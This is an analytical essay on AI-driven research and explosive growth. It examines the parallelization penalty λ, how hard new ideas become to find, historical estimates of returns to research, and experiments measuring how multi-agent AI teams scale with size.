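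But automation also causes a jump in R. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million human researchers, if expert-level AI costs as much to run as today's systems. Frontier companies now employ thousands. For a company with 2,000 researchers, an increase to 20 million would be 10,000-fold. If P is just above the present human workforce and easier coordination raises it a thousandfold, to about 2 million, the new workforce would exceed it immediately. Research could still speed up enormously, but about nine tenths of the AI researchers would be unnecessary.

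### Models with a maximum growth rate

The idea that additional researchers might eventually stop helping is older than Trammell's paper. In their review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research could accelerate growth if the work is highly parallelizable, but that growth could remain bounded if basic constraints on the research process persist. A simple equation with such a bound is

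growth rate of A = m · x/(1 + x), with x = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

When x is small, growth is close to m · x, which is the usual research equation. When x is large, growth approaches m and cannot exceed it.

Suppose m is 100% a year, λ is 1 and technology currently grows by 2% a year. A hundred times as many researchers would raise growth to 67%, compared with 200% under the usual equation. Ten thousand times as many would raise it to 99.5%, compared with 20,000%. Estimating the parallelization exponent at today's growth rate would give 0.98, which suggests almost no penalty, but the same estimate after the hundredfold expansion would give 0.33.

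The loop gain G still matters in such a model. If G is below one, research effort does not outpace rising difficulty, and growth never gets near m unless something outside the loop pushes it there. If G is above one, growth accelerates as the standard model predicts, then settles near m. In the earlier illustration, a maximum growth rate means that the ceiling on research effort rises exactly fast enough to offset rising difficulty, with p = β/λ. The model with parallelization technology is more general because the ceiling can also rise faster or more slowly.

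Ord derives a maximum growth rate from the time each round of AI improvement takes. Developing a successor to the most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades, improving the methods for the main training run takes months, and rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds. He expects each of these times to approach a minimum. At that point, growth becomes exponential if every round still improves AI by a constant proportion.

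The maximum growth rate could be very high. Suppose the first round of research takes 13 weeks, each round is 10% shorter than the last, and each improves AI by 10%. With no minimum round length, infinitely many rounds would fit into 130 weeks. If each round must take at least a week, the rounds stop getting shorter after about 120 weeks. AI then improves about 142-fold a year, compared with less than 1.5-fold at the start. Ord describes a similar path, in which growth starts at the speed of human research, accelerates, settles at a much faster machine speed, and finally levels off as AI approaches its limits.

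Even with a minimum time per round, growth can outpace any exponential if the gain per round keeps increasing. That requires a growing research force to accomplish ever more in each round. Limits on coordination make this harder, so combined with serial depth they can bound growth where a minimum round time alone would not.

### Better researchers and better coordination

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He objects that the usual evidence for an explosion, and especially for its timing, leaves out a parameter. He also lists ways AI could speed up research without adding researchers. AI systems could develop better judgement about which ideas to pursue, and develop it much faster than people can. They would also presumably not leave a leading lab to found a competitor, and in some growth models, keeping research together in this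 way greatly helps technology advance.

AI teams could also become more varied than human ones. For now, copies of a model share the same biases, which severely limits how much a large number of them can contribute. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers can reshape artificial neural networks far more easily than human brains, so he expects further training to eventually produce more diverse teams.

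Researcher quality may matter more than it does in the standard models. Like Tadepalli, Chan and colleagues suspect that no number of weak researchers could replace a brilliant one. If so, gains in capability would increase research effort by more than the proportional amount that Chan and colleagues assume in their calculation.

Improvements in researcher quality could also justify a constant λ. Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers makes research 40% faster, and that a somewhat more capable model has the same effect. A forecaster can then count each gain in capability as a doubling of the research force. After ten gains, the count is 1,024 times as high and research is about 29 times as fast. The count represents better researchers, so it doesn't matter whether 1,024 times as many copies could work together. This argument holds only if each gain in capability speeds up research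 as much as the one before. It also addresses the coordination problem better than it addresses serial depth, because a brilliant researcher may need fewer experiments but still has to wait for each one to finish.

AI could work on the ceiling directly, too, by inventing better ways to divide and combine research. Suppose parallelization technology has a research equation of its own, with exponents λ′ and β′. While P is the smaller quantity, it also limits the effort that can go into improving P, so

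growth rate of P ∝ P^(λ′ − β′)

If λ′ exceeds β′, the ceiling rises faster and faster until it no longer limits research. If λ′ is smaller, the ceiling rises ever more slowly unless progress elsewhere, such as faster chips, helps lift it. This condition has the same form as the one for a software runaway, but it concerns the returns to a kind of research that hardly anyone has studied. Trammell argues that research on raising the ceiling faces the same constraints as any other research, and he proposes experiments with growing numbers of AI agents to measure those constraints.

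### Growth without faster research

A ceiling on research does not limit the copying of machines. When machines can do all the work of production, growth accelerates even if technology keeps improving at the same steady rate as before. In an example from Trammell and Korinek, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

If a ceiling holds technology to steady growth, the result is what Aghion and colleagues call a Type I explosion, in which output stays finite at every date. With a constant λ above zero, the result would be a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite.

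The delay can be long. Suppose investment initially adds 10% to the capital stock each year, wear and tear removes 5%, and technology improves by 2% a year. Capital grows by 5% a year at first, 15% a year after 35 years and 35% a year after 70. If technology improved by 10% a year, growth would pass 30% after about 13 years instead of about 63. A ceiling that rules out accelerating technology can still allow either rate of improvement.

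Scarce land makes the ceiling matter more. Because land is scarce, the capital share stays below one, and growth no longer accelerates when technology improves at a steady rate. For growth to accelerate without limit, technology itself would have to improve at an increasing rate, which again requires rp > 1. Growth could still exceed Davidson's threshold of 30% a year without meeting that condition.

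Machines that can replace workers do not have to be cheap, either. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which a robot that does one person's work always costs the same amount. At first, firms earn more by giving their workers better equipment, but robots become worthwhile as capital accumulates and wages rise. If the exponent on equipment is one third, this happens when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot, so firms start building $2 million robots once they have $1 million of capital per worker. If capital per worker grows by 2% a year, doubling the price of a robot delays the change by about 35 years.

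Ordinary growth would thus eventually make robots profitable without a burst of research, as long as machines that can do all human work can be built at some price. Someone still has to invent them, and a ceiling on research could delay their invention.

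## Whether data can separate the penalty from the rising difficulty of ideas

Even if parallel research has no ceiling and λ is constant, we can learn very little about λ from past growth. In the United States, research effort has grown by about 4% a year since the 1930s, while technology has grown by 1% or 2% a year. Technology may have grown more slowly because the extra researchers duplicated each other's work, or because each new idea took more work than the last. Steady growth lets us estimate only the combined effect of the two, the ratio r = λ/β.

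### Two explanations of the same history

Since β equals λ/r, one can rewrite the research equation as

growth rate of A = c · (R/A^(1/r))^λ

With r = 1/3, the quantity in brackets is R/A³, or research effort relative to the difficulty of finding ideas. When growth is steady, R's growth rate is three times A's, so R/A³ stays constant. Raising it to any power λ gives another constant, and adjusting c offsets the change in size. More years of steady growth therefore add no information about λ.

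The two economies compared earlier, which both have r = 1/3, illustrate the problem:

| | λ = 1, β = 3 | λ = 0.25, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology growth if research effort grows by 6% a year | 2% | 2% |
| Capital share above which growth explodes, with full research automation | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| First effect of 10% more researchers on the pace of progress | 10% faster | 2.4% faster |
| First effect of 1,000 times the researchers | 1,000 times as fast | 5.6 times as fast |
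| Final effect of 1,000 times the researchers on technology | 10 times as high | 10 times as high |

An economist who knew only the first two rows could not tell the economies apart. But if AI suddenly multiplied the research force by a thousand, technology growth would jump from 2% to 2,000% a year in the first economy and to only 11% in the second.

Trammell and Korinek make the same point about the best-known estimate of r, which cannot show whether λ and β are both very low or both very high. In the extreme case where both are zero, technology grows at a constant rate however many researchers there are, so automating research does not speed it up. This case also fits a century of steady growth.

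### Counting the penalty twice

The best-known estimate comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), and an earlier working paper (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) gives the calculation in detail. Bloom, Jones and colleagues measure research effort as American spending on research, software and other intellectual property, divided by the average income of college-educated men. From the 1930s to the 2000s, this effort rose 23-fold, while productivity growth fell by a little less than half. Growth per unit of research effort therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. Productivity grew by about 1.5% a year. Dividing the rate of decline by the rate of productivity growth, before rounding either, gives a difficulty exponent β of 3.4.

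This calculation sets λ to one, so it attributes the whole decline to rising difficulty. If researchers duplicated each other's work, the β of 3.4 already includes the resulting loss. Applying a parallelization penalty on top of this β would then count that loss twice.

Bloom and colleagues repeat their calculation with λ = 0.75. Research productivity then falls by 4.1% a year instead of 5.3%, which corresponds to a β of about 2.6:

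| Calculation | λ | β | r | Capital share required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 3.4 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Penalty, with β estimated again | 0.75 | 2.6 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Penalty counted twice | 0.75 | 3.4 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The error grows with the penalty. Combining λ = 0.25 with β = 3 gives r = 0.08, which makes an explosion seem to require a capital share of 0.92 instead of the correct 0.67. For an economy with a capital share of 0.9, this mistake would mean predicting steady growth instead of an explosion.

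Lowering λ alone is correct if the penalty becomes heavier than it was in the past, for example because AI researchers duplicate more work than people do. The earlier examples that hold β fixed describe this kind of change. The penalty could also become lighter, and then the result depends heavily on which explanation of the past is right. If AI researchers faced no penalty at all, r would stay at 1/3 in the first economy above but rise from 1/3 to 4/3 in the second, which is enough for an explosion at any capital share.

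### Estimates of the returns to research

The ratio r is easier to estimate than λ, but the estimates still differ widely. For the whole American economy, the working paper's β of 3.4 implies r = 0.29. The published version's β of 3.1 gives r = 0.32, the value Erdil and Besiroglu use.

Part of the apparent rise in the difficulty of ideas may come from a change in who does research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, find that researchers rose from 0.6% of the American labor force in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017. The share of workers with a college degree rose from about 10% to 37% over the same period. If the most able people were already doing research in 1960, those who joined later were less able on average.

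Bloom and colleagues believed that their measure allowed for less able researchers, who earn less and so add less to research spending. But they divide spending by an average wage, which can also fall when less able researchers join. Suppose the number of researchers doubles and each newcomer is half as able as the others and earns half as much. Effective research and spending both rise by 50%. The average wage falls by 25%, so measured research effort doubles, just as the number of researchers does.

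Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from pay. Researchers who moved to other work earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession were less able than the typical researcher. Pay among graduates also became more unequal as college expanded, as one would expect if the expansion brought in less able people. Their model implies that average researcher ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. An update, Ekerdt and Wu (2026), puts the fall at 52.6% by 2021.

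The estimate assumes that the distribution of ability in the population did not change. If pay became more unequal for other reasons, the true fall was smaller. The update adds evidence from patents that inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s collected about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for patent year. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that this gap could partly reflect differences in experience, since new inventors may have more to learn than they used to.

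Their correction for falling researcher ability raises predicted long-run growth, and therefore r, by a factor of 1.85. This raises an r of 0.32 to about 0.6, the value Trammell and Korinek cite. The fall in ability ends once research stops taking a growing share of the workforce, whereas λ applies to any increase in the number of researchers. If an estimate already corrects for ability, its λ should therefore cover only duplication and waiting.

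The choice of data matters about as much as the correction for researchers' ability. Ekerdt and Wu's own count of researchers since 1960 implies β = 1.8, or r = 0.56, before that correction.

Returns are much higher for computer chips. The value of 5 used earlier is the ratio of growth in transistor counts, which was 35% a year between 1971 and 2014, to growth in research effort, which was 6.8% a year. The productivity of chip research fell faster than the productivity of research in general, but only because effort grew so quickly. If λ = 1, β is only 0.2.

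The estimate of r depends on whose research counts. The narrowest industry-wide count gives an r of about 7, and the broadest gives 4.6. Counting only Intel's research gives 2.6, because Intel was tiny in 1971 and grew much faster than the industry. The estimate also depends on the unit of output. If a chip's usefulness rises only with the square root of its transistor count, r for usefulness is half of r for transistors.

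For AI software, Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Eth and Davidson, who find that the computing power needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers grew a little more slowly than this efficiency, which puts r above one. More recent work gives similar or higher values. Tadepalli's efficiency ratio is 1.07, and the exponents that Chan and colleagues use imply an r of about 1.4.

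The last column of the table supposes that machines do all research and that technology throughout the economy responds to research as it does in that row:

| Technology | Source | r | Capital share required |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | Bloom and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| American economy, corrected for ability | Ekerdt and Wu | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Corn yields | Bloom and colleagues | 0.14 to 0.22 | 0.78 to 0.86 |
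| Growth of individual firms | Bloom and colleagues | 0.56 to 1.1 | 0.44 or less |
| Chip density | Bloom and colleagues | 5 | any |
| AI software | Eth and Davidson | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 or less |
| AI software | Chan and colleagues | 1.4 | any |

The figures for firms are the least convincing, because a firm can grow by taking customers from its competitors. Bloom and colleagues also leave out decades in which a firm shrank. For cotton, which is not in the table, r is 0.4 with one measure of research, but β is negative with another, which would mean that better yields became easier to find.

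### Attempts to estimate the penalty by itself

Growth has not been perfectly steady, and the departures could in principle reveal λ. Suppose research effort has long grown by 3% a year and technology by 1%, and growth in research effort then doubles to 6% for 30 years. Over those 30 years, technology growth averages 1.40% a year if λ = 1 and β = 3, and 1.11% if λ = 0.25 and β = 0.75, so the evidence about λ is a difference of about 0.3 percentage points a year.

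Estimates of r are also less accurate in such periods. Dividing technology growth by research growth gives 0.23 in the first economy and 0.19 in the second, although r is 0.33 in both. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warn in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) that this common shortcut can mislead when λ is small, because technology then adjusts slowly to a change in research effort.

The research equation has three unknowns, λ, β and c, so an estimate needs at least three periods of data, or four if there is even simple random noise, and in practice many more. Erdil and colleagues report that a model with λ = 0, where research effort has no effect on progress, often fits about as well as any measure of effort they try. The estimates of λ, β and r also change substantially with the assumption made about luck. A large research force has fairly predictable results if each researcher's luck is independent,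 but not if good and bad years affect everyone at once.

Many economists have instead used patents, which provide far more observations than national productivity does. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates from patent data and from comparisons of countries. The table converts its exponents on existing ideas to β:

| Evidence | λ | β |
|---|---|---|
| American patents, studies from 1988 to 1993 | 0.12 to 0.34 | not estimated |
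| United States and Germany | 0.10 to 0.48 | 0.17 to 0.9 |
| Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | 0.20 to 0.85 | −0.19 to 0.98 |
| International data | 0.21 | −0.44 |

These estimates favor a heavy penalty and a slow rise in difficulty. At λ = 0.12, doubling research effort adds only 9% to the flow of patents, and at 0.34 it adds 27%. Two reviews of the wider literature, which Erdil and colleagues summarize, also find fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort and only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas.

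Such estimates of λ are probably too low. Random errors in measuring research pull them toward zero. If half of the variation in reported research spending comes from accounting, a true λ of 0.6 will look like 0.3. Changes in patent law have a similar effect because they can change the number of patents without any change in research. The negative values of β, which would make growth explode even without more researchers, are also hard to believe.

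Other errors raise the estimates. Firms and countries spend more on research when they see promising opportunities, so some of the extra patents would have come anyway. A firm may also win a patent that a competitor would have received a month later. The firm's records then show a full return to its research, although society gained almost nothing.

A research subsidy could help separate cause from effect, because it raises spending for reasons unrelated to scientific opportunity. But some of the money may go to higher salaries. If a subsidy doubles research spending and salaries rise by 30%, the amount of research rises by only 54%. If λ were one, progress would also rise by 54%, and an economist who looked only at spending would infer a λ of 0.62. A wartime surge in research also moves scientists out of other fields, so counting only the military inventions would miss the discoveries those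 scientists would have made elsewhere.

Sudden migration provides another kind of test. Ekerdt and Wu cite a 2019 study by Peters that used the expulsions of Germans after the Second World War to estimate a growth model with many regions. His result corresponds to β = 0.12, which would make r about 8 without a penalty. The estimate for the United States is β = 3.1, so far from Peters's that the two probably measure different things. A region that gains workers can adopt methods already in use elsewhere, which is much easier than inventing new ones.

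λ may also be lower when research expands suddenly than when it expands gradually. Bloom and colleagues expect that doubling research within a year would cause more duplication and draw in less suitable people than doubling it over decades. If so, an estimate from a sudden expansion would be more relevant to a rapid increase in AI researchers, while an estimate from long-run growth would be more relevant to a slow increase.

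The value of 0.75 for λ has much weaker support than its frequent use suggests. Bloom and colleagues use it as an example in an appendix, to check that research productivity still falls when λ is below one. They do not estimate it, and they write that there is no consensus on the right value. Some other values are above one, including 1.2 from Kremer's rough calculation using world population and the 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use for AI research.

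### Research that the estimates leave out

An advance in materials science may improve computer chips even though no chip maker paid for it. Bloom and colleagues point out that such spillovers would make chip research look more productive, so they don't weaken the main finding that its productivity fell. They could still distort the estimate of r. If discoveries in other fields caused half of the progress in chips, r for chip research would be about 2.6 instead of 5.

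Bloom and colleagues abandoned some case studies because of the same problem. The price of light, for example, fell because of electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not find a measure of research that covered all of these. National estimates have this problem too, because American firms use discoveries from abroad. If foreign research grew faster than American research, the true input grew faster than the measured input, and the estimate of r is too high.

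Leaving out research from the early years causes the opposite error. If official figures missed much of the research done in the 1930s and later became more complete, measured effort rose faster than actual effort, and r is higher than it appears. The figures are still incomplete. Ekerdt and Wu mention that Walmart reports no research spending, despite its long record of rapid growth.

Technology is hard to measure too. Economists usually calculate productivity as the part of output growth that capital and labor cannot explain, so errors in measuring output, capital or labor end up in A. For China between 1978 and 2004, Erdil and colleagues compare an estimate of 3.6% annual productivity growth with another close to zero. For the same research effort, the first would imply a substantial r and the second an r near zero. American data are less controversial but have similar problems. Productivity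 also rises when workers move to better-run firms, and counting that gain as new technology overstates r.

For software, the most important omission is probably computing power for experiments. Tadepalli's estimate of r, 1.07, is based on staff as the only input. If computing power for experiments has the same exponent as staff and grew fourfold a year, the combined input grew 3.1-fold a year, compared with 2.4-fold for staff alone. The estimate of r would then fall to about 0.8, from above the threshold for a software runaway to below it.

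A shortage of another input can also look like a parallelization penalty. If a lab doubles its staff but not its chips, progress may rise by only 20% because people are waiting for experiments. A regression on staff alone would then give a λ of 0.26, even if nobody duplicated any work. More chips would fix the shortage but would not stop researchers from repeating each other's work.

Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure how well labor and computing power substitute for each other in AI research. A similar trial could estimate λ by assigning teams of different sizes to comparable projects, with the same computing power per researcher. It would avoid most of the problems with historical data, but it could cover only the team sizes a lab can afford to test.

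## Whether AI researchers face the same penalty as people

Nearly all estimates of r = λ/β come from research done by people. Good ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking, so β could stay the same when AI researchers replace human ones. But AI researchers may divide work better or worse than people do, which would give them a different λ. Estimates of r from human research would then no longer give the threshold for explosive growth.

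Suppose β is 3 and machines do all the research. Growth then explodes if the capital share α exceeds 1 − λ/3, where λ now applies to AI researchers. That threshold is 0.67 at λ = 1, 0.75 at λ = 0.75, and 0.83 at λ = 0.5.

The value of β is as uncertain as λ for people, but much of this uncertainty cancels. Since β equals λ/r for people,

r for AI = r for people · (λ for AI)/(λ for people)

With r = 1/3 for people, the threshold is 0.83 whenever AI's λ is half the human λ, regardless of the human value. If both are 0.5, the threshold is still 0.67. Calculating the threshold therefore requires comparing AI agents with people, even if the experiment on AI agents is perfect.

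If AI automates nearly the whole economy, growth can be explosive even when AI's λ is well below the human value. There is less room for a lower λ when AI improves only its own software on a fixed stock of chips. With the exponents that Chan and colleagues use, 1.40 and 1.01, a runaway in this software loop requires AI's λ to be more than 72% of the human value.

λ differs between AI and human teams only if AI's proportional advantage changes with team size. If ten AI researchers do twice as much as ten people, and ten thousand do twice as much as ten thousand people, research is faster, but λ and the threshold for explosive growth stay the same.

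### Why AI researchers might divide work better

Trammell expects copies of an AI system to be easier to coordinate than people. A simple model in *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much this could matter. If each agent spends 1% of its time communicating with each of the others, the team's productive time peaks at about 50 agents, who do the work of 25. If communication took a tenth of the time, the peak would come at 500 agents, who would do the work of 250. In a reporting hierarchy, however, the average agent spends at most 2% of its time communicating, however large the team, so reducing that time would hardly affect λ.

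Copying also avoids the fall in average ability that Ekerdt and Wu find when human research expands. Adjusted for ability, the share of American workers in research rose only 1.2-fold between 1960 and 2017, instead of 2.3-fold. A laboratory that copies its best AI researcher gets the same ability every time. (This counts as an advantage only if the estimate of r for people does not already correct for ability.)

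Human researchers duplicate some work because rival firms race for the same patent. A single laboratory can give its AI agents different projects and let them read all the results. Competing laboratories would still repeat each other's work, but if there are always five of them, the loss is at most a factor of five at any scale and doesn't lower λ. Duplication lowers λ when the number of rivals grows with the amount of research. AI research could therefore have a higher λ than human research if it grows inside a few existing laboratories.

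A laboratory with a hundred times the computing power can run a larger, more capable AI model instead of a hundred times as many copies. Since it would choose the best mix of size and number, the return on additional computing power cannot be lower than the return on additional copies. Larger AI models are not a complete substitute for more copies, though, because a runaway in Tadepalli's model requires gains in efficiency as well as in capability.

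### Why copies might get in each other's way

Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas and 100 researchers, each of whom picks one at random. Together they cover about 63 of the ideas. If nine tenths of their picks fall on the same ten ideas, they cover only about 19. A list that assigns a different idea to each researcher would cover all 100, so the duplication is easy to fix when someone can write the list. Assigning work does not help with an idea that no copy would think of.

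Shared blind spots also weaken checking. If three reviewers each miss a tenth of errors, independently of one another, together they miss one in a thousand. Three copies of an AI that overlook the same things could still miss close to a tenth.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which communication spread good ideas among AI agents, but their proposals became more uniform as soon as they read one another's full solutions. Results in *AReaL-RSI* (2026) fit this. Agents tried to speed up programs that run on graphics chips, working independently, with shared results, or with shared results and specialized roles. The specialized teams' programs took 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those of independent agents, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than those of agents that only shared results. The 33.9% gap is larger than any gap with the independent agents,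 so agents that only shared results must have done worse than independent ones in at least one case.

Someone also has to combine the agents' work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that in a coding experiment, the share of contributions that agents merged fell as the number of agents rose from 10 to 80, steeply for older models. Zarov and colleagues describe an earlier project by Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic, in which sixteen agents built a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The agents stopped gaining from parallel work when they all ran into the same bug.

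The teams that Zarov and colleagues trained seem to have learned to avoid this problem. The share of their software plans that gave different agents different components fell from 71% early in training to 36% by the end. The share in which one agent wrote the central code while others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. Splitting up the writing apparently hurt these teams more than it helped.

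### Repeated attempts and divided work

Agents working in parallel can all attempt the same problem or each take a part of it, and the returns are very different. If they all attempt the same problem and each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts produce at least one success 9.6% of the time, and a hundred do so 63% of the time. The chance of success at first grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, as if λ = 1, but more attempts add almost nothing once success is nearly certain.

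When attempts are scored and only the best one counts, returns to additional attempts fall sooner. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred 2.5, and the best of a thousand 3.2. Correlation between attempts reduces these gains. A correlation of 0.75 halves them, so it takes about 600 attempts to match ten independent ones.

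Dividing work among more agents can keep increasing output as long as the work has enough separate parts. A search for security flaws is close to ideal because agents can look through different files. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. According to *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of the study, the group found 266 flaws and produced about 27 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models write. Agents that worked separately found 21 flaws and produced about 6.5 million tokens.

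The group did four times as much work as the separate agents and found nearly 13 times as many flaws, a raw exponent of 1.8. That figure does not account for the larger area the group searched, and about half of its finds lay outside the core directories that the separate agents had to search. Within those directories, the group found several times as many flaws while using about the same number of tokens per flaw, which is roughly what λ = 1 would predict. Twelve flaws appeared in both sets of results.

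Adding agents may also reduce output when the agents serve as a filter. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) used one to seven agents to look for gaps in existing research and kept the gaps on which they agreed. Going from one agent to seven reduced the number of gaps per task from 6.2 to 3.9. The average quality score was highest with three agents, at 3.39 compared with 2.97 for one, and the best score stayed at about 4. An exponent fitted to the number of gaps would be negative, even though the agents were filtering as intended.

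### Experiments with larger teams

The cleanest way to measure λ is to fix a goal and time how long teams of different sizes take to reach it. In the research equation, progress depends on the sum over time of R^λ, so the time that N agents need is proportional to N^(−λ). Final scores after a fixed time are harder to interpret because the last few points are often the hardest to gain, so a small improvement could reflect a low λ or a high β.

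*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes the largest comparison of team sizes. Teams of up to 1,024 agents had six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch without internet access. With no central manager, each agent chose a subtask, told the others, and merged its code when done. On five especially hard programs, the average share of tests passed was 19.3% with one agent, 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On one of these programs, the document converter pandoc, the share was 33.9% with one agent, 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

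The pandoc runs also allow an estimate of λ from the time taken to pass a fixed goal of 30%. Eight agents had first passed it at the 90-minute check, 32 agents at the 60-minute check and 128 agents at the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents took a third of the time, which gives λ = log 3/log 16, or about 0.4. Because the checks were half an hour apart, the real value could be as low as 0.25 or well above 0.4.

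Zarov and colleagues studied smaller teams, with a chief executive agent and up to eight specialists. On long tasks, the amount of code rose with the number of specialists to the power 0.41. The exponent was 0.31 for tasks with a fixed specification and 0.66 for open-ended ones. These figures probably understate the returns to team size, because they leave the chief executive out of the head count. Zarov and colleagues calculate that output proportional to total team size would have given an exponent of 0.73. Dividing by 0.73 as a rough correction gives about 0.4 for fixed tasks and 0.9 for open-ended ones. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, especially when the specification limits how much code there is to write.

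Coordination accounts for only part of the penalty in these teams. It took 12% of working time in teams with one specialist and 30% in teams with eight. If coordination were the only loss, productive time would grow as total team size to the power 0.85.

On 12 benchmarks, the same teams scored about as well on average as a single agent that wrote the same number of tokens, and their calculated time was about a third as long. For a full team of nine, a threefold speedup implies an exponent of 0.5. Tokens written in parallel were about as useful as those written in sequence, so most of the loss probably came from agents having to wait. Eight independent attempts, followed by a step to choose the best, got similar scores but took nearly twice as long as the team.

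Tan and colleagues provide another rough estimate from a programming contest. They took agents that had stopped making progress, cleared their memories, and let each continue from the best solution so far with 30 more proposals. One agent improved its score by 4.5%, four separate agents by 7.0%, and four that could see each other's solutions by 9.2%. Comparing four agents with one gives exponents of 0.3 without sharing and 0.5 with it. Each setup had only three runs, and the results varied a lot. The groups of four also started from better solutions, which may have been harder to improve.

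| Experiment | Number of agents | What it measures | Rough exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, rebuilding pandoc | 8 to 128 | Time to pass 30% of tests | 0.4 |
| Zarov and colleagues, fixed specification | 2 to 9 | Lines of code | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Zarov and colleagues, open-ended tasks | 2 to 9 | Lines of code | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Zarov and colleagues, 12 benchmarks | 1 and 9 | Time to a similar score | 0.5 |
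| Tan and colleagues, separate agents | 1 and 4 | Gain from 30 proposals each | 0.3 |
| Tan and colleagues, shared solutions | 1 and 4 | Gain from 30 proposals each | 0.5 |

A single exponent may not describe large and small teams equally well. *AIRA_2* (2026) uses a law in which the performance of research agents depends on the logarithm of their number multiplied by the logarithm of time. If the number enters as log(1 + N), going from 10 to 100 agents multiplies the agent factor by 1.9, and going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by 1.5, so the penalty gets heavier as the team grows. However, this result follows from the form of the law, which also assumes that performance levels off at a score of 100.

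Some of the most impressive runs do not yield an exponent. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with about 10,000 agents working at once in the group that found the proof. Zarov and colleagues note that OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent. They also report that Anthropic tested teams of 1 to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks and found diminishing returns. *ENPIRE* (2026) gives each additional agent its own robot for experiments, and larger groups find a working method much sooner. Because equipment increases along with the number of researchers, a shortage of equipment cannot be mistaken for a parallelization penalty.

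If AI's λ were between 0.3 and 0.7 and people's were 1, the threshold would be a capital share between 0.77 and 0.9. But human teams may do no better than AI on the same tasks. Zarov and colleagues cite two studies of open-source software projects. One found that output rises more than in proportion to team size, and the other found that it rises less. Most of the AI experiments also cover only a few hours of engineering, so planning and dividing the work takes up a large share of the time. In one of Zarov and colleagues' tests, teams of two and four specialists fell behind a single agent at first, overtook it after about 0.4 hours and stayed ahead for the rest of the 12-hour test.

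Coordination can also improve with training. Zarov and colleagues trained a model for teamwork, and it did better as a team than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Two other models did worse in the same team setup on 12 of the 16. A low exponent for one model and set of tools is therefore weak evidence about what later systems could do.

### When agents run out of ideas within reach

Adding more AI agents can bring diminishing returns for reasons unrelated to parallel work. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples, while AI agents pick quickly but reach only the lower branches. One agent may then be worth as much as one person, even though two agents are worth less than two people.

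Suppose one person and one agent would each find 10% of the possible improvements in a month, but only 20% of the improvements are within agents' reach. Two people would find 19% and two agents 15%. Ten people would find 65% and ten agents just under 20%.

In a team-size experiment, this could easily look like a parallelization penalty. But in the model, only the total amount of agent effort matters, so one agent working for ten months finds exactly as much as ten agents working for one month. The agents have used up the ideas they can find, rather than duplicating each other's work or waiting for results. This is a form of rising difficulty that affects agents sooner than people. A more capable AI model would help, but spreading the work over more time would not.

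Cunningham and Shetty estimated, from a loose reading of the evidence in early 2026, that agents could do the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on a well-studied problem before they stalled. OpenAI's later Navier–Stokes proof suggests that agents can now do much more before stalling. The model still explains why an estimate of λ from a weak system may be too low for a stronger one.

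### The tests that Trammell proposes

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger populations of AI agents a well-defined research problem and measuring their progress over a fixed period. His example is NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete publicly to train as fast as possible. By Cunningham and Shetty's count, competitors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 records, starting in May 2024. Trammell would look for the number of agents beyond which adding more mostly duplicates work or makes coordination harder, and would measure how far better tools raise that number.

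The test has to separate λ from rising difficulty, and giving every team the same goal would do this better than giving every team the same amount of time. Suppose one agent needs 100 days to reach a target training time. With λ = 0.5, ten agents would need 32 days, a hundred would need 10, and a thousand would need about 3. If a thousand also needed 10 days, that would be evidence of a ceiling on the speedup from adding agents. Each agent would need its own chips for experiments. Running a single agent for as much total working time as the largest team would show whether the agents had run out of ideas they could find.

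Nobody appears to have published this test as of early December 2026. METR (2026) uses a constrained version of the NanoGPT competition, but to assess how capable a model is. The closest experiment, by Tan and colleagues, used nanochat, another small language model. With the same total budget, one agent and four separate agents produced equally good models on average. If the four worked side by side, they needed roughly a quarter of the time, which would imply λ = 1. But single agents in these experiments tended to get stuck as their records of past attempts grew, so the comparison may be biased in favor of the larger group. Four agents are also far too few to reveal a ceiling.

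Cost should not prevent a larger test. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) estimates that the four-day Navier–Stokes run would cost an outside customer several million dollars. An AI company could afford a series of smaller runs.

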